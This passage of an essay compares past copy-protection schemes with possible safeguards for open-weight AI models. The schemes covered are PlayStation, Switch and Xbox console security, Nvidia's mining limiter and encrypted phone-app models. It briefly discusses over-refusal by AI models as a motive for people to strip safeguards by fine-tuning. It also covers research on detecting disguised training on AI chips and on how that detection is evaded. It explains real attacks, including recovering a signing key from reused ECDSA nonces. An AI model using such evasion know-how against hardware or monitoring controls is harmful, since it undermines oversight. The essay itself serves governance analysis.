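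Those pressures apply to organisations much more than to individuals. A company has an address, assets, employees who may report it and customers who may ask about its licences. MGE never learned who had cracked its software, but it could sue GE. Activation helps in such cases because somebody has to install a fake server or run a tool to get around it, which makes unlicensed use hard to explain as an accident. Windows Central made a similar distinction about Massgrave's scripts, saying that Microsoft was often unlikely to detect a person who used them but warning that businesses in particular could get into trouble.

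Companies appear to feel this pressure. In BSA's survey, 43% of IT managers named a lower risk of legal problems as a leading benefit of keeping software licensed, and 54% said they had a formal written policy on it, up from 41% in 2015. Only 35% of workers knew of such a policy, so the people who install the software don't always know the company's rules. Revenera advises software companies to treat unlicensed business users as sales prospects, which makes sense only if the seller can identify them and they would rather pay than be sued.

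A lock like this can be easy to break and still be worth its cost, as long as most of the revenue comes from customers who can be held to account. The same approach could discourage a hospital or a bank from running an open-weight model without its safeguards. It would do little to stop someone who downloads the model anonymously to get help with a weapon, since that person has no contract to lose and is already planning a far more serious crime than breaking a licence.

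## Game consoles: PlayStation 3, Nintendo Switch and Xbox One

Console makers have far more control over their devices than Microsoft has over Windows PCs, which other companies build and which keep Windows activation records on a disk that the owner can rewrite. Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft each choose their console's chip, write its operating system, approve its games and run its official online shop. Consoles are therefore the strongest test of copy protection, because these companies should be the best placed to stop owners from running copied software.

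Console makers often sell consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports on a talk by Microsoft engineer Tony Chen. If a console's owner plays only pirated games, the maker may never recover that loss.

### The chain of trust

A console is supposed to run only programs that its maker has approved. The maker marks its approval with a digital signature, a number calculated from the program and a secret called the private key. The console holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Someone who takes a console apart and finds this key still can't sign programs, whereas a DVD player had to contain a secret that would unlock films.

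When the owner turns the console on, the checks run in order:

1. The chip runs its boot ROM, the first code, which the factory fixed in the silicon.
2. The boot ROM loads the next program from storage, checks its signature and starts it only if the signature is valid.
3. That program checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks each game.

Engineers call this sequence of checks a chain of trust. The maker can usually fix a mistake in a later program by sending out a corrected version, which the earlier programs check and accept. A mistake in the boot ROM is permanent because no earlier program exists to replace it.

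### PlayStation 3 and the Linux option

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 and let owners install Linux on it through an option called OtherOS. Sony's hypervisor, the kind of program that pirates later used against Denuvo, blocked Linux from accessing games and most of the graphics chip. For three years nobody publicly broke the console's main protections.

Sony left OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux, out of the slimmer model that it launched in September 2009. In January 2010 George Hotz, an American programmer known for unlocking the first iPhone, announced that he had got past the hypervisor on an older console. He had run his code in Linux while disturbing the console's memory with an electrical pulse. On 1 April Sony released a system update that removed OtherOS from consoles it had already sold, and gave security as the reason. Owners who refused the update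 lost access to Sony's online service and to new games that required the update. A group of owners who had bought the console partly to run Linux sued, and Sony eventually paid to settle.

In August 2010 sellers began offering PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the PlayStation 3 play copied games. In December a group called fail0verflow presented a much deeper break at the Chaos Communication Congress. Its members said they wanted Linux back and had no interest in piracy. They argued that hobbyists had left the console alone while it ran Linux, and that hackers broke its security about a year after Sony began removing Linux support.

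Hotz announced his attack after Sony had dropped Linux from the slim model but before the April update, so the timing only roughly fits the idea that removing Linux prompted attacks on the console. Sony also had a real security reason to remove OtherOS, because Hotz had used it to run his code. But the removal gave skilled people who previously had no quarrel with Sony a reason to look for other ways into the console.

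### One random number, used twice

The group found its way in through Sony's signatures. Sony used a standard method called the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which works with five numbers:

- *z* summarises the program, and anyone who has the program can calculate it.
- *d* is Sony's private key.
- *k* is a random number that Sony should choose afresh for each signature and never reveal.
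- *r* is a number calculated from *k*, and Sony publishes it as half of the signature.
- *s* is the other half of the signature.

The formula for *s* is

*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) / *k*

All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Dividing by *k* means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by *k*.

Someone who sees one signature knows *z*, *r* and *s*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, so the private key is safe. But Sony used the same *k* every time. Because *r* depends only on *k*, it was the same in every signature too, and anyone who compared two of them could see the repetition. Two signatures then give two equations with the same two unknowns:

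*s*₁ = (*z*₁ + *r*·*d*) / *k*

*s*₂ = (*z*₂ + *r*·*d*) / *k*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *r*·*d* and leaves *s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *k*. Rearranging this gives *k*, and putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁) / *r*

Small numbers modulo 23 show the whole calculation. Suppose the private key *d* is 7, the reused *k* is 5, and *r* is 11. The maker signs two programs whose summaries are 3 and 9:

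- For the first program, 3 + 11 × 7 = 80, and 80 / 5 = 16, so *s*₁ = 16.
- For the second, 9 + 11 × 7 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. Since 5 × 8 = 40 also leaves 17, *s*₂ = 8.

An attacker who knows only the summaries and the signatures can now work backwards:

- 3 − 9 = −6, which is the same as 17 modulo 23, and 16 − 8 = 8. Since 8 × 5 leaves 17, *k* = 5.
- 16 × 5 − 3 = 77, and 77 / 11 = 7, so *d* = 7.

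The numbers Sony actually used were nearly 50 digits long, so nobody could have guessed the key. But a computer can calculate it from two of Sony's signatures in a fraction of a second. As with the stolen Blu-ray keys, nobody had to find a flaw in the cipher. Sony made its mistake on its own premises, in how it created the signatures, so even a perfect boot ROM would not have helped.

Anyone with the private key could sign a program that existing consoles would accept as Sony's. Days after the presentation, Hotz published the key for one of the earliest programs in the chain, and Sony could not replace that program on the consoles it had sold. If Sony had made every console reject the old signatures, customers' existing games would have stopped working. Later system updates used new keys for new software, but consoles that stayed on older versions could still run unauthorized programs.

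### Sony's lawsuit against Hotz

Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in federal court in California in January 2011, partly under section 1201, which the film studios had used against Eric Corley. The court ordered Hotz to take the key down and later let Sony demand records of who had visited his website. The two sides settled at the end of March. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent order barring him from similar work on Sony's products.

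The key was already public by then. In February, a Twitter account that Sony's marketers ran for a fictional executive had repeated it, apparently without recognising it. The lawsuit came too late to keep the most important key secret, but it took one talented attacker away from Sony's consoles, which can matter when there are few such attackers, as with Denuvo.

### Nintendo Switch: a fault in the silicon

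Nintendo built the Switch, released in March 2017, around a version of the Tegra X1, a chip that Nvidia designed and also used in its own devices. In April 2018, the researcher Katherine Temkin and, separately, fail0verflow disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. Its recovery mode accepted data over a USB cable and copied as much as the sender requested without checking that it would fit, so the excess overwrote the memory that controlled what the chip did next. An attacker could therefore run any program before the console checked any signatures.

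Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by the end of March 2018 and could not fix any of them with an update. It could fix new ones at the factory, because the chip has fuses that the manufacturer can set once, before shipping, to change how the boot ROM behaves. Corrected consoles reached shops from about the middle of 2018, and a new version of the chip followed in 2019. People who wanted to modify a console learned to identify the older ones by serial number. Nintendo could still ban modified consoles from its online service, which mattered mainly to owners who played against others.

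Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, used the Switch to argue that game protection will always fail against people who have the device in their hands. The corrected hardware partly supports his argument, because by 2020 attackers could break that too, but they had to open the console and solder a chip inside. This took skilled work on every console, whereas the earlier attack needed only a cable and some free software.

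### The case of Gary Bowser

A group called Team Xecuter sold devices and software that let Switch owners play pirated games, and it later sold chips for the corrected consoles. It protected its own software with a licence check, and researchers reported that the program could lock a console's storage if someone tampered with it.

Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic, publicised the group's products and ran websites for it. Dominican authorities arrested him in September 2020 and sent him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty to trafficking in circumvention devices and to a related conspiracy. In February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil one, although he had earned only about $320,000 from the group over seven years. Prosecutors named a Frenchman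 as the group's leader, but had not brought him before an American court by the time of Bowser's sentencing.

Team Xecuter was the kind of target that is easiest to prosecute, a company with products, suppliers and a public salesman. Its chips became scarce after the arrests, but others copied the design. By 2023 hobbyists could do the same job with a cheap general-purpose microcontroller and free software, much as programmers had earlier written replacements for DeCSS.

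### Xbox One: trusting a single chip

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. People who wanted to play pirated games had hacked every earlier console since the first Atari, according to *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), which summarizes a talk about how Microsoft tried to prevent this on the Xbox One. Chen had worked on the console's chip with its manufacturer, AMD.

A PC security team normally protects the owner from outsiders, but Chen's team treated the owner as the attacker. It assumed that the owner could read or alter anything outside the main chip, including the flash storage, the hard disk and even the working memory. The chip itself was the exception, because its features were only 28 nanometres across and altering them would cost far too much. 3mdeb reports how the design followed from this:

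- A separate security processor inside the chip runs the boot ROM and checks each later stage.
- The main key is available only to the boot ROM, and each later key disappears once the console has used it.
- The chip decrypts a game and encrypts it again with a different key before putting it in memory, so someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled data.
- The operating system's files are read-only, and an update replaces them whole, so a restart returns the console to a state that Microsoft has approved.
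- Fuses in the chip record which versions are too old, so an owner can't go back to a version with a known flaw.

Microsoft also wanted breaking the protection to cost more than ten games, or about $600, because few people would then do it to save money. The team did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor laboratory. Chen described people who had bought several consoles, scraped their chips away layer by layer and worked out where to drill. According to 3mdeb, they succeeded, but nothing public came of it.

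The design also limited the damage from ordinary software flaws. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a talk at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse, explains that the keys change with each software version, so someone who broke one version could not use its keys to decrypt or run later updates and games. AACS LA had wanted the same result from revocation, which took months. In 2024, a researcher published a way to run unapproved code in one part of the Xbox's software, but it didn't let people play pirated games, and Microsoft closed it with an update.

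The boot ROM was the one important piece of code that Microsoft could not replace. Its designers kept it to about 19 kilobytes of executable code and surrounded it with defences. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists some of these, including random delays that make attacks hard to time. Microsoft's security director, Dave Weston, called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* suggests that hackers took the remark as a dare.

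### The Bliss attack

In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, showed that he could break the Xbox One's boot ROM with an attack he named Bliss. It uses voltage glitching, which cuts the chip's power for a tiny fraction of a second so that the chip skips or garbles an instruction. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* compares it to a hack of the previous model, the Xbox 360, that tampered with the console's reset signal. Attackers could not use that method on the Xbox One.

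Gaasedelen couldn't watch the boot ROM run, because Microsoft had switched off the connections that engineers use for testing. He measured the chip's power use and other faint electrical signals and worked out from them what the code was doing. The attack then needed two glitches in a single start-up:

1. One made the chip skip the code that switches on its memory protection.
2. The other disturbed the chip while it was copying data that the attacker had supplied, so that it jumped to the attacker's own code.

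Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one start-up in 10,000. Finding the right timing took somewhere between 100,000 and several million restarts. A machine can do this unattended, and if each attempt took one second, 10,000 would take just under three hours and a million about 12 days. The greater burden was on Gaasedelen himself, who had to build new measuring equipment and reconstruct the code from indirect clues. According to a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes testing for this kind of fault, repeating the work would be far beyond most development teams.

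When the attack works, it gives full control of the console, including the security processor. Pure Xbox quotes Gaasedelen as saying, "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything". The owner can run unapproved code at every level and decrypt the console's software and games. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update.

### What Bliss does not open

Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. There is no public break for the Xbox One S (2016), the Xbox One X (2017) or their successors, the Series S and Series X, probably because Microsoft changed the hardware. According to the slides for *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), the Xbox One X had protection against glitching. The slides also quoted an old rule that a computer no longer belongs to its owner once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and said that Microsoft aspired "to do more".

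The Xbox One attack has to be repeated on each console. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* explains that the owner has to remove parts from the circuit board and solder on a microcontroller. Somebody may build a chip that automates the glitches, which would make the attack easier, but it would still require soldering. The attack also gives no control over Microsoft's servers, which can refuse to let a modified console play online.

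The games are more exposed because the later models play the same ones. A person with one modified 2013 console can in principle decrypt a game and share the copy. By Biddle and colleagues' standard, the Xbox One's protection is strong for consoles but weak for their contents once anyone has broken it. However, an unmodified console won't run the decrypted copy, and Tom's Hardware points out that most of the games are available in better versions on the PC. TechSpot expects little harm to Microsoft, since newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One, and thinks people who preserve old software will benefit most.

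### Strong design or few attackers

The Xbox One's protection lasted 148 months, compared with 13 for the Switch. This is the best evidence in the history of copy protection that a lock can last for a product's whole commercial life while the product is in its owner's home. But, as with Denuvo, a lock can also last because few people attack it. If 148 months were the median in the first-break calculation, the number of attackers times each one's monthly chance of success would be about 0.005. That could mean one determined attacker with a 0.5% monthly chance or fifty with a 0.01% chance each.

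Another console from the same month helps to separate the two explanations. In 2019 Chen claimed that the PlayStation 4 had also gone nearly six years without a crack, but Kotaku says that people considered it jailbroken by 2016. (A jailbreak is a way of running software that the maker has not approved.)

| Console | Released | First public break | Official way to run amateur software |
|---|---|---|---|
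| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | Linux, until April 2010 |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | 2016 at the latest | None |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Developer Mode, from 2016 |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | None |

Developer Mode lets Xbox One owners install their own programs, including emulators, which imitate older consoles. The idea behind it is older than the Xbox One. When hobbyists who wanted to run Linux joined pirates in attacking the first Xbox, it was broken before its two rivals, including the PlayStation 2, for which Sony had supplied Linux. In *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware hacker who had broken the first Xbox, described a long talk with Microsoft's security architects about separating protection against piracy from the rules on which programs could run, so that amateurs could write software without helping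 pirates.

Microsoft promised in July 2013 that ordinary Xbox Ones would work as developers' machines. Until then, such machines often cost more than $10,000, according to tlhIngan's summary, *Microsoft Will Allow Indie Self-publishing, Debugging On Retail Xbox One*. Developer Mode arrived in 2016, and a console can't play shop-bought games in that mode. Kotaku reports an argument by the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer, which Microsoft has not made itself, that Developer Mode probably removed most of the motive to hack the console, since most people wanted emulators.

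Pirates also had less reason to try hacking the Xbox One. The PlayStation 4 outsold it two to one, and someone who wanted a pirated Xbox game could usually look for the PC version instead.

A shortage of motivated attackers explains only part of the Xbox One's record. The console had no Developer Mode for more than two years after launch, and it remained unbroken in that time while the PlayStation 4 was hacked. How the Xbox One was eventually broken is also better evidence of its strength than how long it lasted. Attackers broke the PlayStation 4 through its software, while the only public route into the Xbox One's boot ROM required new measuring equipment and up to millions of restarts, and didn't work on later models. The design probably explains most of the console's resistance in the first years, and the shortage of motivated attackers helped it last so long afterwards.

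AI developers could reduce the motive to attack their models by refusing fewer harmless requests. A model that refuses many of them gives thousands of skilled people an innocent reason to remove its safeguards and publish the result. But this will work less well than it did for Microsoft, because fine-tuning a model takes so much less work than attacking a boot ROM that even a mild annoyance is reason enough to do it.

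### What the maker keeps after the sale

Sony's response to a PlayStation 5 jailbreak in late 2026 shows how an online service and new games can strengthen copy protection. The jailbreak, released in September for system versions 7.00 to 13.60, let practically anyone with such a console play games without paying. Sony blocked it in version 14.10, which owners had to install to go online. In *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, Harper (2026) advised people looking forward to *Grand Theft Auto VI*, the year's biggest game, to think twice before using the jailbreak.

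On 19 October a programmer called Gezine posted a video that seemed to show version 14.10 broken too. According to Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, the break would not have been enough to play copied games, because it gave control of the operating system's core but not of the hypervisor beneath it. Sony then released four security updates, on 21 October, 2 November, 18 November and 3 December. Players had to install the third to start *Grand Theft Auto VI*. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) says that the public jailbreaks reportedly work only on older versions, so an owner has to choose between free old games and new ones.

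Sony also pays people to report flaws, which gives some skilled attackers a reason to help the company. A hacker known as Jordy received $50,000 for one in September, but in late November Jordy was advising people who wanted a jailbreak not to install further updates.

Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, argues that hackers have mostly left Microsoft's current consoles alone because Microsoft treats its customers better, for example by planning digital licences for games that people own on disc. They have done so even though *Grand Theft Auto VI* was announced for those consoles too. The PlayStation 5 is also a more attractive target, with more than 100 million shipped, and Microsoft's consoles inherited the design that had held up so well in the Xbox One. Goodwill may have helped, but Barr offers no evidence that would separate its effect from these other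 causes.

The Xbox One shows that durable protection is possible for a company that controls the chip and the software and can make new games depend on updates. Its games also stay encrypted until they reach a chip that Microsoft designed. An open-weight model, by contrast, runs on any sufficiently powerful computer and works just as well without updates or an internet connection. Some companies want to copy part of the console approach by sending encrypted weights only to trusted hardware. They would still have to decide how large an attacker's budget to defend against. Microsoft needed to make an attack cost more than about $600 because its typical attacker wanted free games, but someone who wants help with a weapon might spend far more.

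## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining: blocking one use of a general device

A games console runs only the programs its maker has approved, but a graphics card runs almost anything. In 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics cards, tried to slow down cryptocurrency mining on its cards while leaving all other work at full speed. This limit is more like an AI safeguard than copy protection on films is, because Nvidia's customers already had full use of their cards for games, video editing or research, much as someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it for everything except the few tasks its developer wants it to refuse.

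Nvidia's limit targeted the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid people called miners to help secure its records. Miners repeated a fixed calculation with different inputs until one gave a result the network accepted. A card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, so a higher hash rate earned more money. Ethereum's calculation, Ethash, constantly reads random parts of a table several gigabytes in size, and graphics cards have the fast memory this requires. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) cites a Tom's Hardware report that miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards during the boom. These purchases added to a shortage of cards for gamers.

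### How the limiter worked

Nvidia announced on 18 February 2021 that its RTX 3060, due a week later at $329, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect the mining. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote for Nvidia that the driver looked for "specific attributes" of the mining algorithm, but did not name them. The most likely one is mining's constant random reads from a large table, because few other programs use memory that way. The driver's other checks included the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer, according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. This connection is often narrow in machines that hold many mining cards.

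Owners can replace a driver, so Nvidia also used the card's firmware, the built-in software that starts the card, to enforce the limit. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* explains that the firmware accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature. Nvidia told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). Smith called the arrangement "essentially a software security/DRM system".

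Nvidia offered miners an alternative, a line of mining-only cards without display outputs, but it was not very attractive. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists the fastest of these cards at 86 million attempts per second on 320 watts, and the RTX 3080, a gaming card without the limit at the time, at 98 million on 224 watts. A miner could also resell the RTX 3080 to a gamer later.

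### How miners got their speed back

| Date | Event | Share of full Ethereum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the complete limiter | 100% on some RTX 3060 systems |
| Late May 2021 | Nvidia starts shipping limited versions of three more models | About 50% |
| 15 August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner gets partly around the limit | 68–70% |
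| 7 May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full bypass | About 100% on most limited cards |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash gets around most of the newest version | 90% |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | None left to limit |

Nvidia defeated its own limiter before any outsider had publicly done so, by releasing a driver that lacked part of it. Driver 470.05 was a test version for developers and people trying out previews of Windows. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Reports in early March that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter were false, according to The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter*.

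The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and it had no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies stayed online. Before its release, miners could not escape the limit by installing an older driver, since every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 contained the limit. Smith pointed out that the damage was reduced because the driver worked only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still held.

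Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia restored the limit in driver 466.27, but the update didn't affect anyone who kept the leaked driver. New cards were easier to protect, and AleksandarK's *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU* reported that Nvidia planned a revised chip with the limiter.

In May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said that the new cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards already sold would keep their full speed. Sony, by contrast, had removed Linux from PlayStation 3 consoles that people already owned.

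NBMiner was the first public program to recover some of the lost speed. However, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) noted that private mining groups had already claimed to have workarounds, which they did not share, just as SlySoft had not shared its spare AACS keys. Other miners downloaded fake unlocking programs that contained malware.

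The hacking group Lapsus$ tried to extort Nvidia in early 2022. It allegedly stole a terabyte of the company's data and demanded updates that would remove the limiter, according to Forkast. It also tried to sell what it claimed was a driver that unlocked the cards. Several alleged members were later arrested, apparently before the group could publish a bypass.

NiceHash's full bypass came more than 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 108–110 million attempts per second, up from 77 million. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported a similar gain in a test by the Polish site Benchmark.pl. Two models released in 2022 had a third version of the limiter, which NiceHash partly defeated less than two weeks after the full bypass, according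 to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Nvidia could have responded with a better driver, but owners of older cards could have declined to install it.

The limiter slowed Ethereum mining on most of the cards that carried it until the full bypass, which came four months before Ethereum replaced mining with a different way of securing its records. It never applied to the RTX 3090, or to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards that Nvidia made before the extension of May 2021, so miners who owned those cards were unaffected.

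### Did gamers get more cards?

Nvidia said it wanted to get more cards to gamers at better prices. No published study appears to have separated the limiter's effect on prices or supply from other factors, such as the chip shortage throughout 2021 and sharp swings in cryptocurrency prices. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) noted that card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022, so they fell both before and after the full bypass. Nvidia disclosed its sales of mining-only cards in only some of its financial reports, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), which makes it hard to tell how many miners it diverted to them.

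NiceHash said the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", according to Digital Money Box's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'*, though NiceHash makes its money from miners.

Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 mining at full speed earned about $5 a day in profit, so a card bought at the official price would pay for itself in about 66 days. With the limiter halving its speed, that would take at least 132 days. A miner who expected Ethereum mining to last another year would still have bought the card, and AleksandarK wrote that many people found mining with it profitable even with the limiter on.

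The limiter halved a card's mining speed, which reduced its earnings, so its effect depended on how profitable mining was. In early 2021 mining was so profitable that many miners could still make money at the reduced speed. In May 2022 Tom's Hardware calculated that an RTX 3080 Ti would need nearly a year to break even without the limiter. Ethereum was expected to abandon mining before then, so few people had reason to buy the card for mining at any speed. The limiter would have made the most difference between those extremes, when a card was worth buying for mining at full speed but not at half speed.

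### Telling mining apart from other work

Nvidia could not build a gaming card that was incapable of mining, because games need the same fast memory and arithmetic. The driver therefore had to detect mining while the card was running. It could miss mining, or it could mistake a game or a scientific simulation for mining and halve the card's speed for an honest customer.

Mistakenly slowing other work becomes a large share of a detector's actions when mining is rare. If 100 of every 10,000 jobs are mining and a detector classifies 98% of both mining and other jobs correctly, it catches 98 mining jobs but also slows 198 of the 9,900 others. Two thirds of the jobs it slows are not mining. A company that sells cards to gamers would probably set its detector to act only at a high confidence level, and miners could then look for ways to stay just below it. NBMiner's partial recovery looks like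 the result of such a search, though the limiter's inner workings are not public.

Other miners got around the definition of the forbidden use with programs that mined Ethereum at about 70% of full speed and used the rest of the card's capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency. Nvidia wanted to discourage people from buying cards for mining, but its driver could detect only particular calculations. Any detector has this problem, because it has to look for something measurable instead of the user's purpose.

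Ethereum mining was still easy to target. The network accepts only correct results from one published algorithm, so miners could change the timing of their work or mix it with something else, but they couldn't replace the calculation. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), which describes a way to spot hidden mining from a processor's activity, notes that miners could add meaningless operations to avoid detection, but that this would reduce their hash rate and profit.

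Dangerous requests to an AI model have no fixed form. A medical student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, and the model does the same computation for both. Someone can also easily reword a question or split it into parts that look harmless. Refusal training has to teach the model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Filtering the training data avoids that task, but Nvidia had no equivalent because it could not remove its chips' ability to mine.

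### The same problem on AI chips

Some proposals for governing AI would have to solve a version of Nvidia's problem on a larger scale. To enforce a limit on training powerful models, regulators or cloud companies would need to know whether a chip is training a model or only running one (inference). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying such work reliably, even when customers disguise it, as an unsolved problem.

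Researchers have since made progress in identifying what a chip is running. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. For five rounds, they alternated between finding ways to disguise training and improving their detector. The detector was 98.2% accurate overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest unfamiliar work.

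Energy use helps the detector recognize training, because training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Someone who hides training therefore has to hide its energy use too, which usually slows the training. But Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip's owner can't falsify the readings, which would require trusted hardware. Nvidia made a similar assumption about its signed drivers.

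Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects classification to be much harder if an agreement bans particular kinds of AI research and not just training, because most realistic bans would not match any simple pattern of chip activity. He also considers chips that run only approved models, and says DRM, the closest precedent, has "a poor track record".

Nvidia has continued to sell cards with limits on particular uses. Its drivers prevented the RTX 4090, a gaming card, from exchanging data directly with other cards, which is useful for AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified drivers in June 2024 that removed this limit. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* cites a forum user's report that the RTX 5090D, a version for China, locks itself after about three seconds of certain kinds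 of work. HWCooling doubted that such a lock would be effective.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes moving such controls from software into the chip's design, where they could slow AI work by degrees when needed. According to its review of earlier work, enforcement mechanisms for AI chips remain largely policy proposals.

A simpler approach is to control whether a chip works at all. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version of the licence scheme that RAND and CNAS had proposed for AI chips, in which a chip stops working when its licence runs out. He thinks this would probably be easier to build than Nvidia's mining limit because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. But it could fail in the same way as the RTX 3060's limit, since an owner could escape the control with a single flawed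 software release that has a valid signature. Petrie's defence, like the Xbox One's, is a record inside the chip of which software versions are too old. This protects only chips that have received the update ruling out the flawed release, and an owner who wants to escape the control has a reason not to install it.

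## Encrypted model weights on users' own devices

The most direct way to apply DRM to AI is to encrypt a model's weights and let only an approved program or chip decrypt them. Users can keep the file and run the model on their own devices, but they aren't supposed to see the weights, just as Blu-ray buyers aren't supposed to see the film's decryption keys. Encryption controls access to the whole model, so unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, it doesn't have to detect forbidden calculations.

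Some developers want such a lock to protect their property, since a competitor who copies the weights gets an expensive model without paying to train it. A lock could also keep safeguards in place, because people who can't reach the weights can't fine-tune them or leave out a filter that the approved program applies. As with films, a lock that some people break can still protect income, but one published copy of the unlocked weights would undo the safeguards for anyone who downloads it.

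Encryption also takes away much of what makes open weights useful. Outside researchers can't examine the model, and users can fine-tune it only if the approved program lets them.

### Models inside phone apps

Phones run small models for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, and app developers have shipped some of these models encrypted for years. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well this protected them. It examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Encrypted files look almost random, so a program could tell which models were encrypted. Developers had left the models unencrypted in 602 of these 1,468 apps (41%), so anyone who unpacked one of those apps could copy its model. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with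 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

The researchers then tested the encrypted models by running apps on their own phones and searching memory for the decrypted model. They got the model to run in 29 apps and extracted it from 18. They reported this as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%. Many apps had bought the same models from the same suppliers, so the 18 extractions affected 347 apps. One loan app had encrypted its models twice, which made no difference because the phone still had to decrypt them before use. WinDVD had exposed film keys in the same way.

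The 29 apps were not a random sample. The team favoured popular models when choosing Chinese apps, and couldn't test many of those apps because they required a local phone number or bank account. But the researchers deliberately used a simple method, so a skilled attacker would probably have extracted more. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe apps from about 2020, and the largest model the researchers listed as extracted was 20 megabytes, hundreds of times smaller than a typical language model.

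The phones already contained trusted hardware, but 54% of the apps with models used the graphics processor, which the trusted hardware couldn't easily use. Sun and colleagues warned 12 companies about their findings and heard back from five. One said it was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

### How confidential computing works

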